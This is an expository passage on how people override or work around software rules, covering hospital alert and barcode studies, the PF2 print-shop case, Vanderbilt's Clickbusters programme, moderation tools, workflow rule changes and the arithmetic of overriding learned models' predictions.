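Reviewers in Nanji's outpatient study had reached the opposite verdict on overrides of the same type of alert, as did those in her team's study of hospital patients, *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2017). Becker's Hospital Review reports that only 2.2% of the overrides of kidney alerts in the hospital study were appropriate. The Brigham researchers suspected that their new system worked less well than a homegrown one would have, partly because it did not calculate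 kidney function automatically or take account of the individual patient. Reviewers in the different studies may also have applied different standards.

Hospitals therefore need to know whether an alert was right for the patient, which usually requires a clinician to read the chart. They also need to check the alerts that doctors accepted, because following a bad alert can deprive a patient of a useful drug. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* did both, for 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode. Its reviewers examined 200 alerts that physicians had overridden and 182 that they had not, and found only 28 of the 382 clinically relevant. So at least 154 of the alerts that physicians did not override were irrelevant, and a study of overrides alone would have missed them.

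A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020. The stated reason was "Will Monitor as Recommended" in 33% of cases, and in another 27.1% the physician said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If those physicians did what they said, they followed the advice even though the system counted them as overriding it. A reviewer could check by looking for the blood tests and dose changes in the patients' records.

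Breaking the override rate down by rule and by clinician helps reviewers choose which charts to read. A doctor's decisions deserve a closer look if the doctor overrides an alert that colleagues accept, and the rule deserves one if everybody overrides it. The breakdown is only a guide, because most prescribers can be wrong about the same thing, as Nanji's kidney alerts show.

To find out whether an alert helps, researchers also need to follow the patients and include a comparison group whose doctors do not see the alert, since some doctors would have changed the order anyway. With Strom's near hard stop, clinicians reordered the drug after 42.8% of alerts instead of 86.5%, and anyone watching only that number would have kept it running. Much of the wider research is too weak to settle such questions. Among the studies that *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*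 (2025) reviewed, only 15.4% of the randomized trials concealed in advance which group participants would be assigned to. Only 21.4% of the before-and-after studies accounted for seasonal changes, which can alter both the patients and the drugs they need.

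## Working around a rule that allows no exception

Some software provides no override, so people must find their own way around a rule when it doesn't fit their case. Schmidt and Simone regard such cases as inevitable for any protocol, and conclude in Proposition 8 of their 1996 paper that people must then deviate from the protocol or circumvent it. Designers who leave out an override therefore can't count on people following the rule.

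### A print shop with its own way of working

In *Workflow From Within and Without* (1995), Bowers, Button and Sharrock describe a British printing company with more than 2,000 staff, which they call Establishment Printers. After a government organization, "The Department", put its printing out to tender, the company ran three print shops inside it, one in London and two in the north of England.

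Work reached these shops unpredictably. Customers at the counter expected copies the same day, larger jobs had ten days, and urgent orders came with little or no notice. Staff tried to keep what Bowers and colleagues call a "smooth flow", in which nobody is swamped while others are idle and no job needlessly delays the rest.

Each job came with a docket (a copy of the order in a see-through jacket) and waited in an in-tray sorted by delivery date. Operators rarely kept strictly to that sequence. A digital machine could print several thousand plain copies while its operator scanned the next few jobs, so operators searched their trays for long routine jobs to run in the background or over lunch.

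They also "jumped the gun" by starting regular jobs before the order arrived, such as when they could print the covers of a monthly report before the customer had sent that month's text. They passed work to whoever was free. At one northern site, a window separated the shop floor from the counter, where a worker called Mary kept simple jobs that she could drop when a customer came in. An overloaded operator could catch her eye through the window, get a nod and hand over a job. Operators also listened to each other's machines, because a change in pitch could mean that a paper tray was nearly empty, and anyone nearby could refill it.

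### One operator, one process, one job number

The Department's tender required the printers to use a system that captured data from the shop floor in real time, and the contract made this requirement legally binding. At monthly audit meetings, the system's reports served as evidence that the company was delivering the promised service. The company chose a program that Bowers and colleagues call PRINTFLOW PF2.

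Office staff registered each job in PF2 and listed the processes it would go through, such as copying and binding. Operators logged their work on keypads around the shop floor. To start a process, an operator entered their name and the job number from the docket. At the end they identified themselves and the job again, and entered the materials they had used and wasted.

PF2 did not control the machines, so operators could still work in any order they liked, but they had trouble recording what they did. A job started before its order arrived had no number, so nobody could log it. If staff entered it later, PF2's record of current work and stock was wrong until then. If they never entered it, the company would be charging The Department for work that, according to the record, nobody had done.

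Each operator could have only one process open at a time. An operator who had logged a long print run could not log the scanning they did while it ran, although the company wanted to bill for scanning separately because it took so much labour. Each process also had to belong to one person. When three people shared a large job, they had to agree whose name to enter, and the other two might appear idle. A colleague who took over a job at lunchtime had to log it under the first operator's name, so the first operator's lunch break disappeared from the record.

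Logging also took time. A job with unusual materials could take several minutes to enter at the keypad, and an operator might handle tens of jobs a day. Two copies took about as long to log as twenty thousand, so logging took up a larger share of the time spent on small jobs. Customers at the counter had to wait while staff typed.

### What it cost to satisfy both

The company couldn't abandon PF2 without breaking its contract. The London staff found two features that helped. One, the "gang job", let an operator enter the materials for several jobs as a single total, which PF2 divided equally among them. A two-copy job and a two-hundred-copy job in the same gang were therefore recorded as using the same amount of materials, and a job printed entirely on white paper might be recorded as using 0.09 of a sheet of blue. Staff could safely use it only when several very similar jobs arrived together.

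The other feature, the "labour charge", let operators enter a finished process while another was still open. London used it for work done in parallel, but operators had to note their start times themselves, and managers could not see the work in progress.

By the researchers' last visits, staff at the London shop had worked overtime every week since the contract began. In six months they had cleared their in-trays within the normal working day only once, after PF2 had been out of action for three days. This suggests that logging caused much of the overtime, but it is a single episode, and the researchers did not measure what else kept the shop busy.

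The northern sites also tried PF2's own features, then stopped using the keypads. Operators organized their work as before and wrote what they had done on the dockets, adding notes in the jacket if needed. At the end of the day or the next morning, one office worker typed everything into PF2. The company could no longer see stock and progress live, but it could still explain each charge to The Department. These sites no longer supplied the real-time data the contract had asked for, and Bowers and colleagues do not say whether The Department knew.

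### Suchman and Winograd on The Coordinator

Bowers and colleagues describe PF2 as a "technology of accountability", a term they take from Lucy Suchman. She means a system, such as a bookkeeper's ledger, for documenting actions that people may have to answer for. She applied the idea to The Coordinator, an office message program, in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993).

Terry Winograd, Fernando Flores and their colleagues based The Coordinator on *speech act theory*, which treats speaking as a way of doing things, such as requesting or promising. In ordinary email, a manager might write that it would be nice to see the figures by Friday, and leave the reader to guess whether this is an order. In The Coordinator, the sender had to choose a category for the message from a short list and enter when the action was due or how it related to earlier messages. The program then tracked the conversation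 through a fixed set of states, such as a request awaiting an answer. Its designers believed that people are often unaware of the commitments they make and would work better if they made them explicit.

Suchman objected partly because what a speaker means often takes shape through the listener's response, so a label chosen in advance may misrepresent it. Her larger objection was political. People who impose categories on others gain a means of controlling them, and The Coordinator also kept a record that colleagues could later use to hold each other to account. The designers wrote that the program had worked best where users were fairly confident of their position and power, and Suchman inferred that it helped maintain the existing order. She also cited field reports that users adopted some parts of the program and ignored others. If so, some of its success may have come from people not using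 it as intended.

Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied with the example of his grandfather, who ran a small business out of his pocket, taking money out when he bought something and putting it in when he made a sale. This worked until the business grew and the tax authorities wanted more than his memory of the year's transactions. Standard accounts are a discipline too, Winograd argued, but they let people do business with others they never meet. An organization with 10,000 employees around the world can't settle every ambiguity face to face, so it also needs some shared structure for requests and promises.

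He conceded that explicit categories suit some work better than others. The technology had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for organizing researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He also agreed that designers need the people whose work they represent to participate, and that it is dangerous to believe any representation captures everything that matters to those people.

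In *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) answered that she objected to some people deciding which categories were good for others, and to designs that presented managers' concerns as everybody's, rather than to categories as such. She accepted that a category system may constrain people or enable them, and that only a study of its use can show which. She acknowledged that her own critique was of the designers' writings. Winograd relied on his side's experience with its own products. The print shop study helps because Bowers and colleagues watched people using such a system, though it was a different program.

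Winograd's argument explains why PF2 was there. The Department was paying an outside company for work it couldn't watch, so it had a legitimate interest in checking the bills. An understanding between Mary and an operator at a window could keep a job moving, but it couldn't justify an invoice to someone in another building. Bowers and colleagues accept that a system like PF2 might be reasonable if the company includes the cost of the extra work in its bid and the customer avoids demands that backfire. In *‘Colour, it’s just a constant problem’*, a later study of the print industry, Martin, O'Neill and colleagues add that it is too easy to criticize a system for fitting existing practice badly, since organizations buy new systems to change how people work.

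But PF2's division of work supports Suchman's concern about who defines the categories. The printers had no say in the rule that each process belonged to one person, and it made their cooperation look like idleness. The Department hardly needed that rule to check a bill, since it mainly had to know how much labour and material a job had taken. The northern sites supplied this from dockets without logging anything as they worked. The case therefore supports Winograd on the need for a shared record and Suchman on the need to ask who designs it, which Winograd largely grants in his concession about participation.

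### Barcodes on doorjambs

Writing up the work at the end of the day is a reasonable compromise when the record is for billing, but it fails when the record is also a safety check that has to happen before somebody acts. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied such a check at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006 (*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, 2008). Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the barcodes on its packaging and the patient's wristband. The software compares them with the doctor's order and raises an alert if the patient, drug, dose or time is wrong.

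The researchers watched nurses, interviewed staff, joined hospital meetings and examined a month of override logs from four of the hospitals. They found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff skipped a step, such as scanning the patient. In another, they recorded a drug as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, they carried out a step differently or added a new one, such as sticking copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs or wearing them on a belt ring.

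Koppel and colleagues traced these workarounds to 31 probable causes, and most workarounds had several. Scanner batteries died, computer carts did not fit into patients' rooms, and patients chewed their wristbands or were asleep. The pharmacy sometimes sent a tablet of the wrong strength. On some drugs, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode.

The system did let nurses give a drug without a confirming scan if they entered a reason, and they used this override for 10.3% of medications and 4.2% of patient identifications. Koppel and colleagues point out that these figures do not measure how common workarounds were. Skipping a scan and entering a reason creates an entry in the override log, but several other workarounds leave what looks like a normal scan.

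| What the nurse does | What the record shows | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scans a copy of the patient's barcode on a doorjamb | The right patient got the drug | Another patient got it |
| Scans one of four packets four times | The patient got four identical tablets | One packet held a different drug or strength |
| Records a tablet as given while preparing it | The patient took it | The patient refused it |
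| Scans a 10 mg syringe of morphine and gives the 4 mg ordered | The patient got 10 mg | The patient got 4 mg |

*Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021), by Patient Safety Solutions, describes a nurse who found a smudged label during the rollout of a barcode system and pasted in a copy from the ordering software. This defeated the check because the system then compared the order with a copy of itself. The article also cites a 2021 observational study by Mulac and colleagues as evidence that problems with barcode systems were still widespread.

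None of the workarounds that Koppel and colleagues identified was malicious, and they accept that some may have helped patients, such as giving an urgent drug without stopping to scan it. They did not study errors or harm, so they cannot say which workarounds are the most dangerous. But a nurse who avoids the scan gets no warning of a mismatched drug or patient. In one year at four of the hospitals, 23,828 such warnings apparently led staff to change what they were doing.

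### What the rule's owner cannot see

When nurses scan barcodes on a ward's doorjambs, hospital managers who read the log may conclude that the nurses check every patient's identity. The log won't show them that the carts are too wide for the rooms, which might be cheap to fix. Similarly, the London print shop's tidy monthly report could not show the Department how much overtime went into producing it. An override at least leaves a sign of trouble, even if it is a vague one. In about 24,600 of the 31,772 medication overrides that Koppel and colleagues counted, the nurse reported only that something would not scan.

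The danger of working around a rule depends partly on whether anyone can correct a mistake afterwards. A stock figure that is out of date on Tuesday evening can be correct by Wednesday morning, but a nurse can't take back a drug that the wrong patient has swallowed. The danger also depends on what the person working around the rule can know. The fork-lift driver who pocketed a *kanban* card could judge what holding it back would do. The barcode scan is meant to catch mistakes the nurse hasn't noticed, such as picking up a packet that looks like the right one, so a nurse who feels sure of the patient and the drug still can't judge that the scan is unnecessary.

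Even experienced workers can misjudge a system they bypass. Martin and colleagues found that print workers threw away colour profiles, which are attached to files to specify how a printer should interpret their colours, because they did not trust them. The workers may often have been right about a particular file, since designers upstream struggled with the technology too. But few people in the process understood colour management well, and a designer whose profile is thrown away cannot find out whether it was any good.

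A false record can also mislead people who had no part in the workaround. A doctor who reads that a patient received 10 mg of morphine, when the nurse gave 4 mg, may misjudge how much pain relief the patient needs next.

Koppel and colleagues doubt that repeating the rules or adding new ones would reduce workarounds, and argue that following a policy should almost always be easier than working around it. They also found that staff often reported workarounds and committees routinely discussed them, so managers could learn a good deal by asking nurses and watching them work, provided they did not punish those who answered honestly. Some causes of workarounds can be fixed without changing the rule, as when one group of hospitals replaced the batteries in all its machines after repeated failures. But if a rule requires nurses to wake sleeping patients to scan their wristbands, someone with authority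 over the rule has to change it.

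## Changing a written rule for good

In the imagined computer version of the S4000 form, the spec-team might override the program to give an absent designer's report to a colleague. If this happens every summer, they would do better to change the rule so that the program sends reports to a named stand-in while the listed designer is away.

A rule that fits the work at first may need changing later. In *Dynamic Change Within Workflow Systems*, Ellis, Keddara and Rozenberg (1995) recall that office staff who saw a researcher's model of their procedures often found it interesting but said they no longer worked that way. Schmidt and Simone (1996) argue that users should be able to define a protocol and later redefine it with lasting effect (Proposition 19), and to control how a change spreads (Proposition 24). For example, the spec-team might want to try the stand-in rule on one module before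 applying it to the rest.

### What an amendment involves

With a paper rule, the S4000 team could have made this change in one meeting, because the people who noticed the problem also wrote the rule and carried it out. With software, a tester may notice the problem, a manager may have the authority to change the rule, and only a programmer may know how.

The tester has to propose the change to somebody who can act on it, ideally with examples of reports that got stuck. These examples can come from past overrides and the reasons people gave for them. Other people who work under the rule then review the proposal for situations the tester missed, such as a stand-in who is also away, or a deadline that has nearly passed when the report changes hands.

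A programmer builds the new version of the rule in a copy of the system and tests it on old reports, including unusual ones, such as a report about a module with no stand-in, which the program might send to nobody. Someone with authority over the rule then approves the new version. The programmer releases it, preferably keeping the old version in case the team needs to go back.

If the program picks a recipient only when the spec-team saves its diagnosis, the new rule won't affect reports already in the absent designer's queue. Those reports, including the one that prompted the change, will stay there until somebody moves them by hand.

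### Clickbusters at Vanderbilt

Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a hospital in Nashville with about 1,000 beds, put dozens of its alerts through a process like this in 2020. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme, called Clickbusters, which recruited doctors, nurses and pharmacists to review and repair alerts. The hospital had already trained 70 people, mostly outside its technical department, to build alerts, forms and reports in its record system, but they had not concentrated on improving existing alerts.

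At the start, 419 alerts fired 488,425 times a week. Of these firings, 42,982 were *interruptive*, meaning they broke into the user's work, typically with a pop-up window. Users accepted 1.5% of all alerts and 9.1% of the interruptive ones.

The organizers sorted the alerts into 141 groups and ranked each group from 1 to 10 for burden and for complexity. They based the burden rank on the number of firings plus ten times the number of interruptive alerts that users overrode. The flu vaccination alerts, with 39,740 firings and 6,681 interruptive overrides, scored 106,550, the eleventh highest. Participants chose an alert from the list and followed ten steps:

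1. Read the alert's logic and find out when it fires and what it lets the user do.
2. Look up how often it fires and how often users accept it, by department and type of user.
3. Search the project-tracking software to learn who built the alert, why, and what has changed since.
4. Look at it as a user would, by examining a random sample of firings, reading override comments and writing to the people who receive it most.
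5. Review the clinical evidence and consult local experts.
6. Decide whether the alert should exist at all, and if so, how to improve it.
7. Discuss the proposed changes with clinical and technical leaders and with users.
8. Make the changes in a development copy of the system, one or a few at a time, and keep the earlier version.
9. Test that the alert appears when it should and only then, and release it.
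10. Check that the change reached the live system, monitor the alert and share the results.

The third step protects against removing a rule whose purpose nobody remembers. The fifth needs some care, because experts on a disease may not be the people who see the alert. McCoy and colleagues give the example of breast cancer screening, where a breast surgeon's advice should be weighed against the views of the primary care staff who usually order the tests.

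Users also disagree with one another. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* draws partly on interviews with 15 clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital. It quotes one who often disagreed with the sepsis alert and doubted that it had ever helped them catch a new case, and another who would put up with false alarms about more serious problems. A reviewer who heard only the first might switch off a warning that the second wants to keep.

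Participants could not put a change into force themselves. According to the hospital, VUMC, the programme's sponsors either decided on a proposal or forwarded it to the relevant clinical committee. McCoy and colleagues say approval was generally quick because the participants had all followed the same analysis and the reviewers could see what they had done.

The organizers also turned the work into a contest. Participants could earn 4 points for analysing an alert, 2 for designing a change, 4 for building it and 5 for evaluating it. The organizers multiplied this total by the sum of the alert's burden and complexity ranks. For an alert with ranks of 10 and 8, someone who did everything except the evaluation earned (10 + 8) × (4 + 2 + 4) = 180 points. The top three won a "golden mouse" trophy and a gift card. This scoring could encourage people to change alerts that were fine, since leaving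 one alone involves no design or building, but participants left 32 of the 84 alerts unchanged.

| | Round 1 (March–May 2020) | Round 2 (June–September 2020) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 | 20 | 24 (some joined both) |
| Alerts reviewed | 29 | 55 | 84 |
| Left unchanged | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Modified | 13 | 29 | 42 |
| Switched off | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Estimated reduction in weekly firings | 49,026 | 22,201 | 71,227 |

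McCoy and colleagues report a total reduction of 15.43%, which is the sum of the percentages for the two rounds. The reduction is 14.6% of the 488,425 firings at the start. VUMC's news item describes all 71,227 eliminated firings as interruptive alerts, which is impossible because only 42,982 interruptive alerts fired each week before the programme began.

More than half of the reduction came from switching off one unnecessary alert about chronic care management, which fired 40,813 times a week. Without that change, the reduction would have been about 6%. The participant who dealt with that alert was a primary care physician, one of five participants out of 24 who were not certified to build alerts. The organizers or technical staff made the changes these five suggested. People can evidently propose a useful amendment without knowing how to program it, as long as someone else programs it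 for them.

The estimate also depends on a correction for other causes, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which began to affect the hospital's work at about the same time. If alerts that nobody had modified fired 20% less often after a round, the researchers counted only 80% of the drop in the modified alerts. This works for an alert that participants switched off, but it overstates the effect of modifying one that still fires. If a modified alert fell from 1,000 firings to 700, the method would attribute 80% of the 300, or 240, to Clickbusters. But a general fall of 20% would have brought the alert down to 800 anyway, so the change removed only 100. The flaw has less effect on the total because one switched-off alert accounted for so much of the reduction.

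Showing users fewer alerts does not by itself mean better care. McCoy and colleagues do not report whether users accepted more of the alerts afterwards, or whether any patient went without a useful warning. Some of the changes look like improvements regardless of how many alerts they prevented. One participant replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with a mark beside the reading in the patient's chart, so a doctor could still see the warning without closing a window.

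The organizers spent about 120 hours preparing the programme, and participants each spent from 2 to more than 20 hours on it. A hospital without a group of trained clinicians could still try the programme, but its technical staff would have more work.

### Communities that write their own rules

Vanderbilt's clinicians could propose changes, but the hospital decided which ones took effect. Some online communities leave that decision to volunteers or members.

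Each Reddit community, called a subreddit, has volunteer moderators who write rules for *AutoModerator*, a program that checks new posts and comments and can remove them or hold them for review. A rule might hold every post that contains a link and comes from an account less than a week old. On Wikipedia, *edit filters* check an edit before the site saves it, and can record it, warn the editor or refuse it. *PolicyKit* (Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein, 2020) describes software that lets a community on a platform such as Slack or Reddit write its own decision procedures as short programs.

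| System | Who can read the rules | Who can propose a change | Who can put it into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoModerator | Usually only the subreddit's moderators | Members can ask the moderators | Moderators with access to the settings |
| Edit filters on English Wikipedia | Anyone, except for private filters | Anyone, on a public request page | Edit filter managers |
| PolicyKit | Members of the community | Whoever the community's constitution allows | Whoever the constitution specifies, such as a majority of voters |

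A subreddit's moderators change a rule by editing a settings page, and the new version applies to the next post. Nobody outside the team has to approve the change, and a mistake affects only that subreddit. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, interviewed moderators of five large subreddits and found that only a few people on a team usually knew how to write the rules. Moderators also tended to keep the rules secret so that spammers could not evade them, which leaves honest members to guess why their posts were removed.

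Reddit now lets moderators write rules that respond while a member is still drafting a post. This reduces the guessing because the member sees a message about the problem and can correct it before posting, although the full rule may remain hidden. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 33 subreddits and found that more posts stayed up and moderators had fewer reports to review. *ModSandbox* (2023) presents a tool that tests a draft AutoModerator rule on posts and points out those the rule may have caught or missed by mistake.

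Wikipedia is more cautious because a single filter can block edits across the encyclopedia. Any editor can request a filter or report a false alarm, but only *edit filter managers*, a small group of trusted editors, can change a filter. They can test a draft filter on recent edits, and they usually have a new filter only record matches for a while before they let it block anything. If a newly changed filter catches too large a share of edits, the software stops it from blocking them.

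Most filters are public, and anyone can look up their conditions and past versions. The private ones mainly target persistent vandals. In 2025, English Wikipedia began hiding the IP addresses of people who edit without logging in, and access to filters that test those addresses is now restricted too.

In PolicyKit, the procedure for changing a rule is itself a rule that the community can change. *Platform policies* govern actions such as renaming a channel, while *constitution policies* govern changes to the policies. A community might start with one administrator who approves everything, then adopt a constitution under which each new policy needs a majority vote or approval from a randomly chosen jury.

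PolicyKit's policies are written in Python code, so members may vote on rules that they have permission to read but cannot understand. *Pika* (Wang, Vincent and colleagues, 2024) replaced the code with a form. In its user study, people who couldn't program wrote policies with the form about two and a half times as fast as programmers wrote them in code. PolicyKit is research software, and far fewer people have used it than AutoModerator or the edit filters.

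### Cases already under way

AutoModerator decides on most posts instantly, so few are still being processed when a rule changes. An order, a bug report or a course of medical treatment can take weeks or years, so the people in charge have to decide what happens to those that started under the old rule.

Some changes are easy to apply. Ellis and colleagues give the example of a company that raises its mileage payment from 20 to 30 cents. Changing the steps of a procedure or their order is harder. They describe an electronics company that approves each order, then ships the part and sends the bill independently. The company decides to bill first and ship afterwards. Both procedures work, but when the change takes effect, an order may have been shipped but not billed. The new procedure archives an order after shipping, so this customer never receives a bill.

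The company could avoid the problem by finishing all its current orders before accepting new ones. Ellis and colleagues call this "flushing" the system and consider it safe but expensive, since the current orders might take years to finish. The company could also cancel everything in progress, or run the old and new versions side by side, but staff would then have to know which version each order was on.

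A simplified example shows how to tell which cases can safely move to a new rule. The old rule requires a company to approve an order, ship the part and then send the bill. The new rule requires it to send the bill before shipping the part. When the new rule takes effect, one order has been approved and shipped but not billed. If the program places that order just after approval, the company sends the bill and then ships a second part. If the program places it just after shipping, which is now the last step, the customer is never billed.

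Rinderle, Reichert and Dadam (2003), in *Supporting Workflow Schema Evolution By Efficient Compliance Checks*, describe a test that several research groups had used to prevent such errors. A case may move only if the new rule could have produced its history, meaning the steps it has gone through so far and their order. If *h* is the history and *P* is the set of all complete and partial histories possible under the new rule, the condition is:

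*h* ∈ *P*, where *P* = {( ), (A), (A, C), (A, C, B)}

| Steps finished | Could the new rule have produced this history? | What happens to the case |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | It moves and goes through A, C, B |
| A | Yes | It moves and goes through C, B |
| A, B | No | It stays on the old rule and goes through C |

Ellis and colleagues use a related definition of a correct change. Whichever way a case continues after the change, either its remaining steps must be a way of finishing under the old procedure, or all its steps, from before and after the change, must form a complete run of the new one. Both careless moves fail this test, because the old procedure would have finished the order with C alone, and neither A, B, C, B nor A, B is a complete run of the new procedure, A, C, B. The definition also rules out changes that leave a case stuck when it could have finished before the change.

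Their own solution, the *synthetic cut-over change*, puts a copy of the old section into the new procedure. Orders already in that section finish there, and every other order takes the new route. They prove that, for procedures that meet certain formal conditions, this is always correct if the new section allows only what the old one did. The electronics company's change qualifies because the old section already allowed billing before shipping. If the new section allows everything the old one did and more, the company can move the orders already in the old section at once, provided it places each at a suitable point. This would apply if the new section let staff check a customer's credit and the stock at the same time instead of one after the other. *ML-DEWS* (Ellis and Keddara, 2000) followed this up with a modelling language for changes to running procedures.

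When steps repeat, the strict history test can keep a case on the old rule unnecessarily. Suppose a treatment consists of A and then B every month, and doctors decide to add C between them. A patient who has finished one cycle and the first step of the next has the history A, B, A. The new rule could not have produced this history, because it would have required C in the first cycle. The patient would stay on the old treatment, possibly for years, although nothing prevents the doctors from doing C next. Rinderle and colleagues solve this by leaving out completed cycles, so the tested history is just A and the patient can move to the new treatment. They also require that the steps already taken read and wrote the same data as they would have under the new rule.

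In 1998, the designers of ADEPT, a system from the University of Ulm, published a way of changing single running cases. *Enabling Adaptive Process-Aware Information Systems with ADEPT2* (Reichert and Dadam, 2009) describes a successor that can also change the rule itself and move running cases to the new version. In the paper's example, a new law requires hospitals to inform patients about the risks of surgery beforehand. The law also covers patients already in treatment, and a hospital can't abort and restart all those treatments. With ADEPT2, it can add the step to every case in which surgery has not begun. A patient who has already had the operation stays on the old rule, because it is too late to inform them beforehand.

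For a long time, ordinary products lagged well behind. In 2003, Rinderle and colleagues reported that some commercial systems applied changes only to new cases, while one called Staffware moved running cases without checking them, which could leave them stuck or crash a program. Cabitza and Simone concluded in *Computational Coordination Mechanisms* (2013) that proposed solutions for flexible coordination had still not been fully realized or generally adopted. Some commercial software can now move running cases. Camunda, a widely used program for running business processes, added this in 2016, but an administrator has to specify which new step corresponds to each old one. An administrator who overlooks orders that have shipped but not been billed could still make the electronics company's mistake.

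A case that passes the history test can move, but somebody also has to decide whether it should. An order that has finished A passes, for example, but moving it may break a promise if the customer placed it on the understanding that the part would arrive before the bill.

### When one team's change breaks another team's rule

Letting people amend the rules they work under is risky because other people's rules may depend on them. Suppose the S4000 team adds a fourth grade of severity, "urgent", between "catastrophic" and "essential". The team's own form still works. But the marketing department may have a rule that the company can't release the instrument while any catastrophic or essential bugs remain. If marketing's program counts only those two grades, it will ignore the urgent bugs and allow the release. The people who changed the form may never have heard of marketing's rule.

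Software can catch some of these problems. ADEPT2 checks that every step will have the data it needs before it starts, so a designer can't delete a step that supplies that data without replacing it. This works because the system has a description of the whole procedure. Marketing's rule might be in a separate program or known only to a manager, and then the system couldn't check it.

One response is to let only a central group change the rules. A group that sees all the rules is more likely to notice a conflict, and hospitals have reason to be careful because the same alert may appear in many departments. But McCoy and colleagues warn that arrangements for governing alerts can become unwieldy, and that "the status quo is not necessarily safe". A faulty alert keeps firing while a committee considers it, and if the wait is long enough, people are likely to find a workaround.

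How much approval a change needs should therefore depend on how far its effects reach. A subreddit's moderators can safely change their own filter by themselves, but an equally small group on Wikipedia can stop edits across the whole site. Within an organization, the stand-in rule affects only who on the S4000 team receives a report, so the team could reasonably adopt it without asking anyone. The new severity grade changes information that marketing uses, so marketing should have a say, or at least a warning and time to adjust its own rule.

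Ellis and colleagues draw a similar boundary mathematically. They treat the changing part of a procedure as connected to the rest only at its entrance and exit. As long as work enters and leaves in the same way, the steps outside can stay the same. This gives teams a practical way to limit the damage from a change, but it deals with the order of the steps, not with what people mean by the information they pass on.

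Suppose the spec-team adds no new grade but gradually starts to call bugs "essential" that it used to call "cosmetic". The form and the steps for handling reports stay the same, and marketing's program counts the reports correctly, but the release is late because of bugs that would not have delayed it a year earlier. Checking the program would not reveal anything wrong, so marketing would have to ask the spec-team what it now means by "essential".

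## Overriding a learned model's prediction

If the spec-team changes what it means by "essential", marketing can at least ask the team about it. Suppose the company replaces the team with a learned model that scores each bug report's severity from 1 to 20. A designer who thinks a score of 6 is too low has nobody to ask and no rule to check the score against.

Doctors who saw the beta blocker alert could tell it was wrong because the patient was already taking carvedilol. An operator who overrides a learned model rarely has such clear grounds. The operator may have *private information*, a relevant fact missing from the model's data, as the fork-lift driver did in knowing about a rush order that was not on the card. Otherwise, the operator has the same facts as the model and disagrees with how it weighs them. Disagreement is usually a weaker basis for an override, because the model's weights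 come from many past cases and the operator would have to judge the same facts better than the model does.

### When an override pays

In a yes-or-no decision, an override turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. If an operator overrides *n* cases, and the model was wrong in a share *e* of them, the number of correct decisions changes by:

*n* × *e* − *n* × (1 − *e*) = *n* × (2*e* − 1)

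This is positive only if *e* is more than one half. So if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps only when the model is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

This is harder than it sounds. In an invented example, a model is right in 850 of 1,000 cases, and a worker overrides 100 of its predictions, 30 of which were wrong.

| | Cases | Correct if nobody overrides | Correct after the overrides |
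|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 900 | 780 | 780 |
| Overridden | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 | 810 |

The worker has some skill at spotting errors, because the model is wrong in 30% of the cases the worker overrides and only 15% of cases overall. But the overrides fix 30 mistakes and introduce 70 new ones, so the number of correct decisions falls by 40. A manager who checked only whether the model's error rate was higher than average in the overridden cases would conclude that the worker was helping.

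An operator needs strong evidence to override a model that is usually right. The doctors who overrode every kidney dose alert at the Brigham were in the opposite position, since most of those alerts were wrong. Suppose a model is right in 85% of cases like the present one. For an error to be more likely than not, the operator's information must be more than 85/15, or about 5.7, times as likely to turn up when the model is wrong as when it is right. This ratio rises to 49 for a prediction that is 98% reliable and falls to 1.2 for one that is 55% reliable. People therefore have the best chance of improving on a model where its predictions are least reliable.

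The threshold moves if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, use the example of a company whose managers get hiring recommendations from an algorithm. Turning down a good applicant costs the company *c*₁, and hiring a bad one costs *c*₂. If the algorithm recommends rejection and the manager hires the applicant anyway, the company saves *c*₁ when the algorithm was wrong and loses *c*₂ when it was right. Such overrides pay if:

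*e* × *c*₁ > (1 − *e*) × *c*₂, which is the same as *e* > *c*₂ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

If losing a good applicant is four times as bad as hiring a bad one, the threshold for changing a rejection into a hire is one fifth. With *e* at 30%, our worker's 100 overrides would then have done more good than harm, provided they were all of this kind. Overrides that reject people the algorithm recommended would do more good than harm only if it was wrong about more than four fifths of them.

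A difference in how much each kind of error harms the company is a poor reason for a manager to override one case. If the algorithm rejects too many applicants, given what the company loses by rejecting them, the company should lower the score needed for a recommendation, which amends the rule for all applicants alike.

### Bail judges and a risk score

To find out whether real overrides improve outcomes, researchers need to know what would have happened without them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) addresses this problem for judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decide which defendants to release before trial. By law, the judges should release most defendants while limiting *pretrial misconduct*, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new offense. Each judge gets a report with risk scores and a recommendation to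 release or detain the defendant.

The scores are sums of points for facts such as age and earlier arrests, which the report lists. A judge can therefore see more of this algorithm than operators can see of most learned models. But a list of points doesn't explain why an additional arrest should count as much as it does, so a judge who disagrees still has no rule to appeal to.

The study covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

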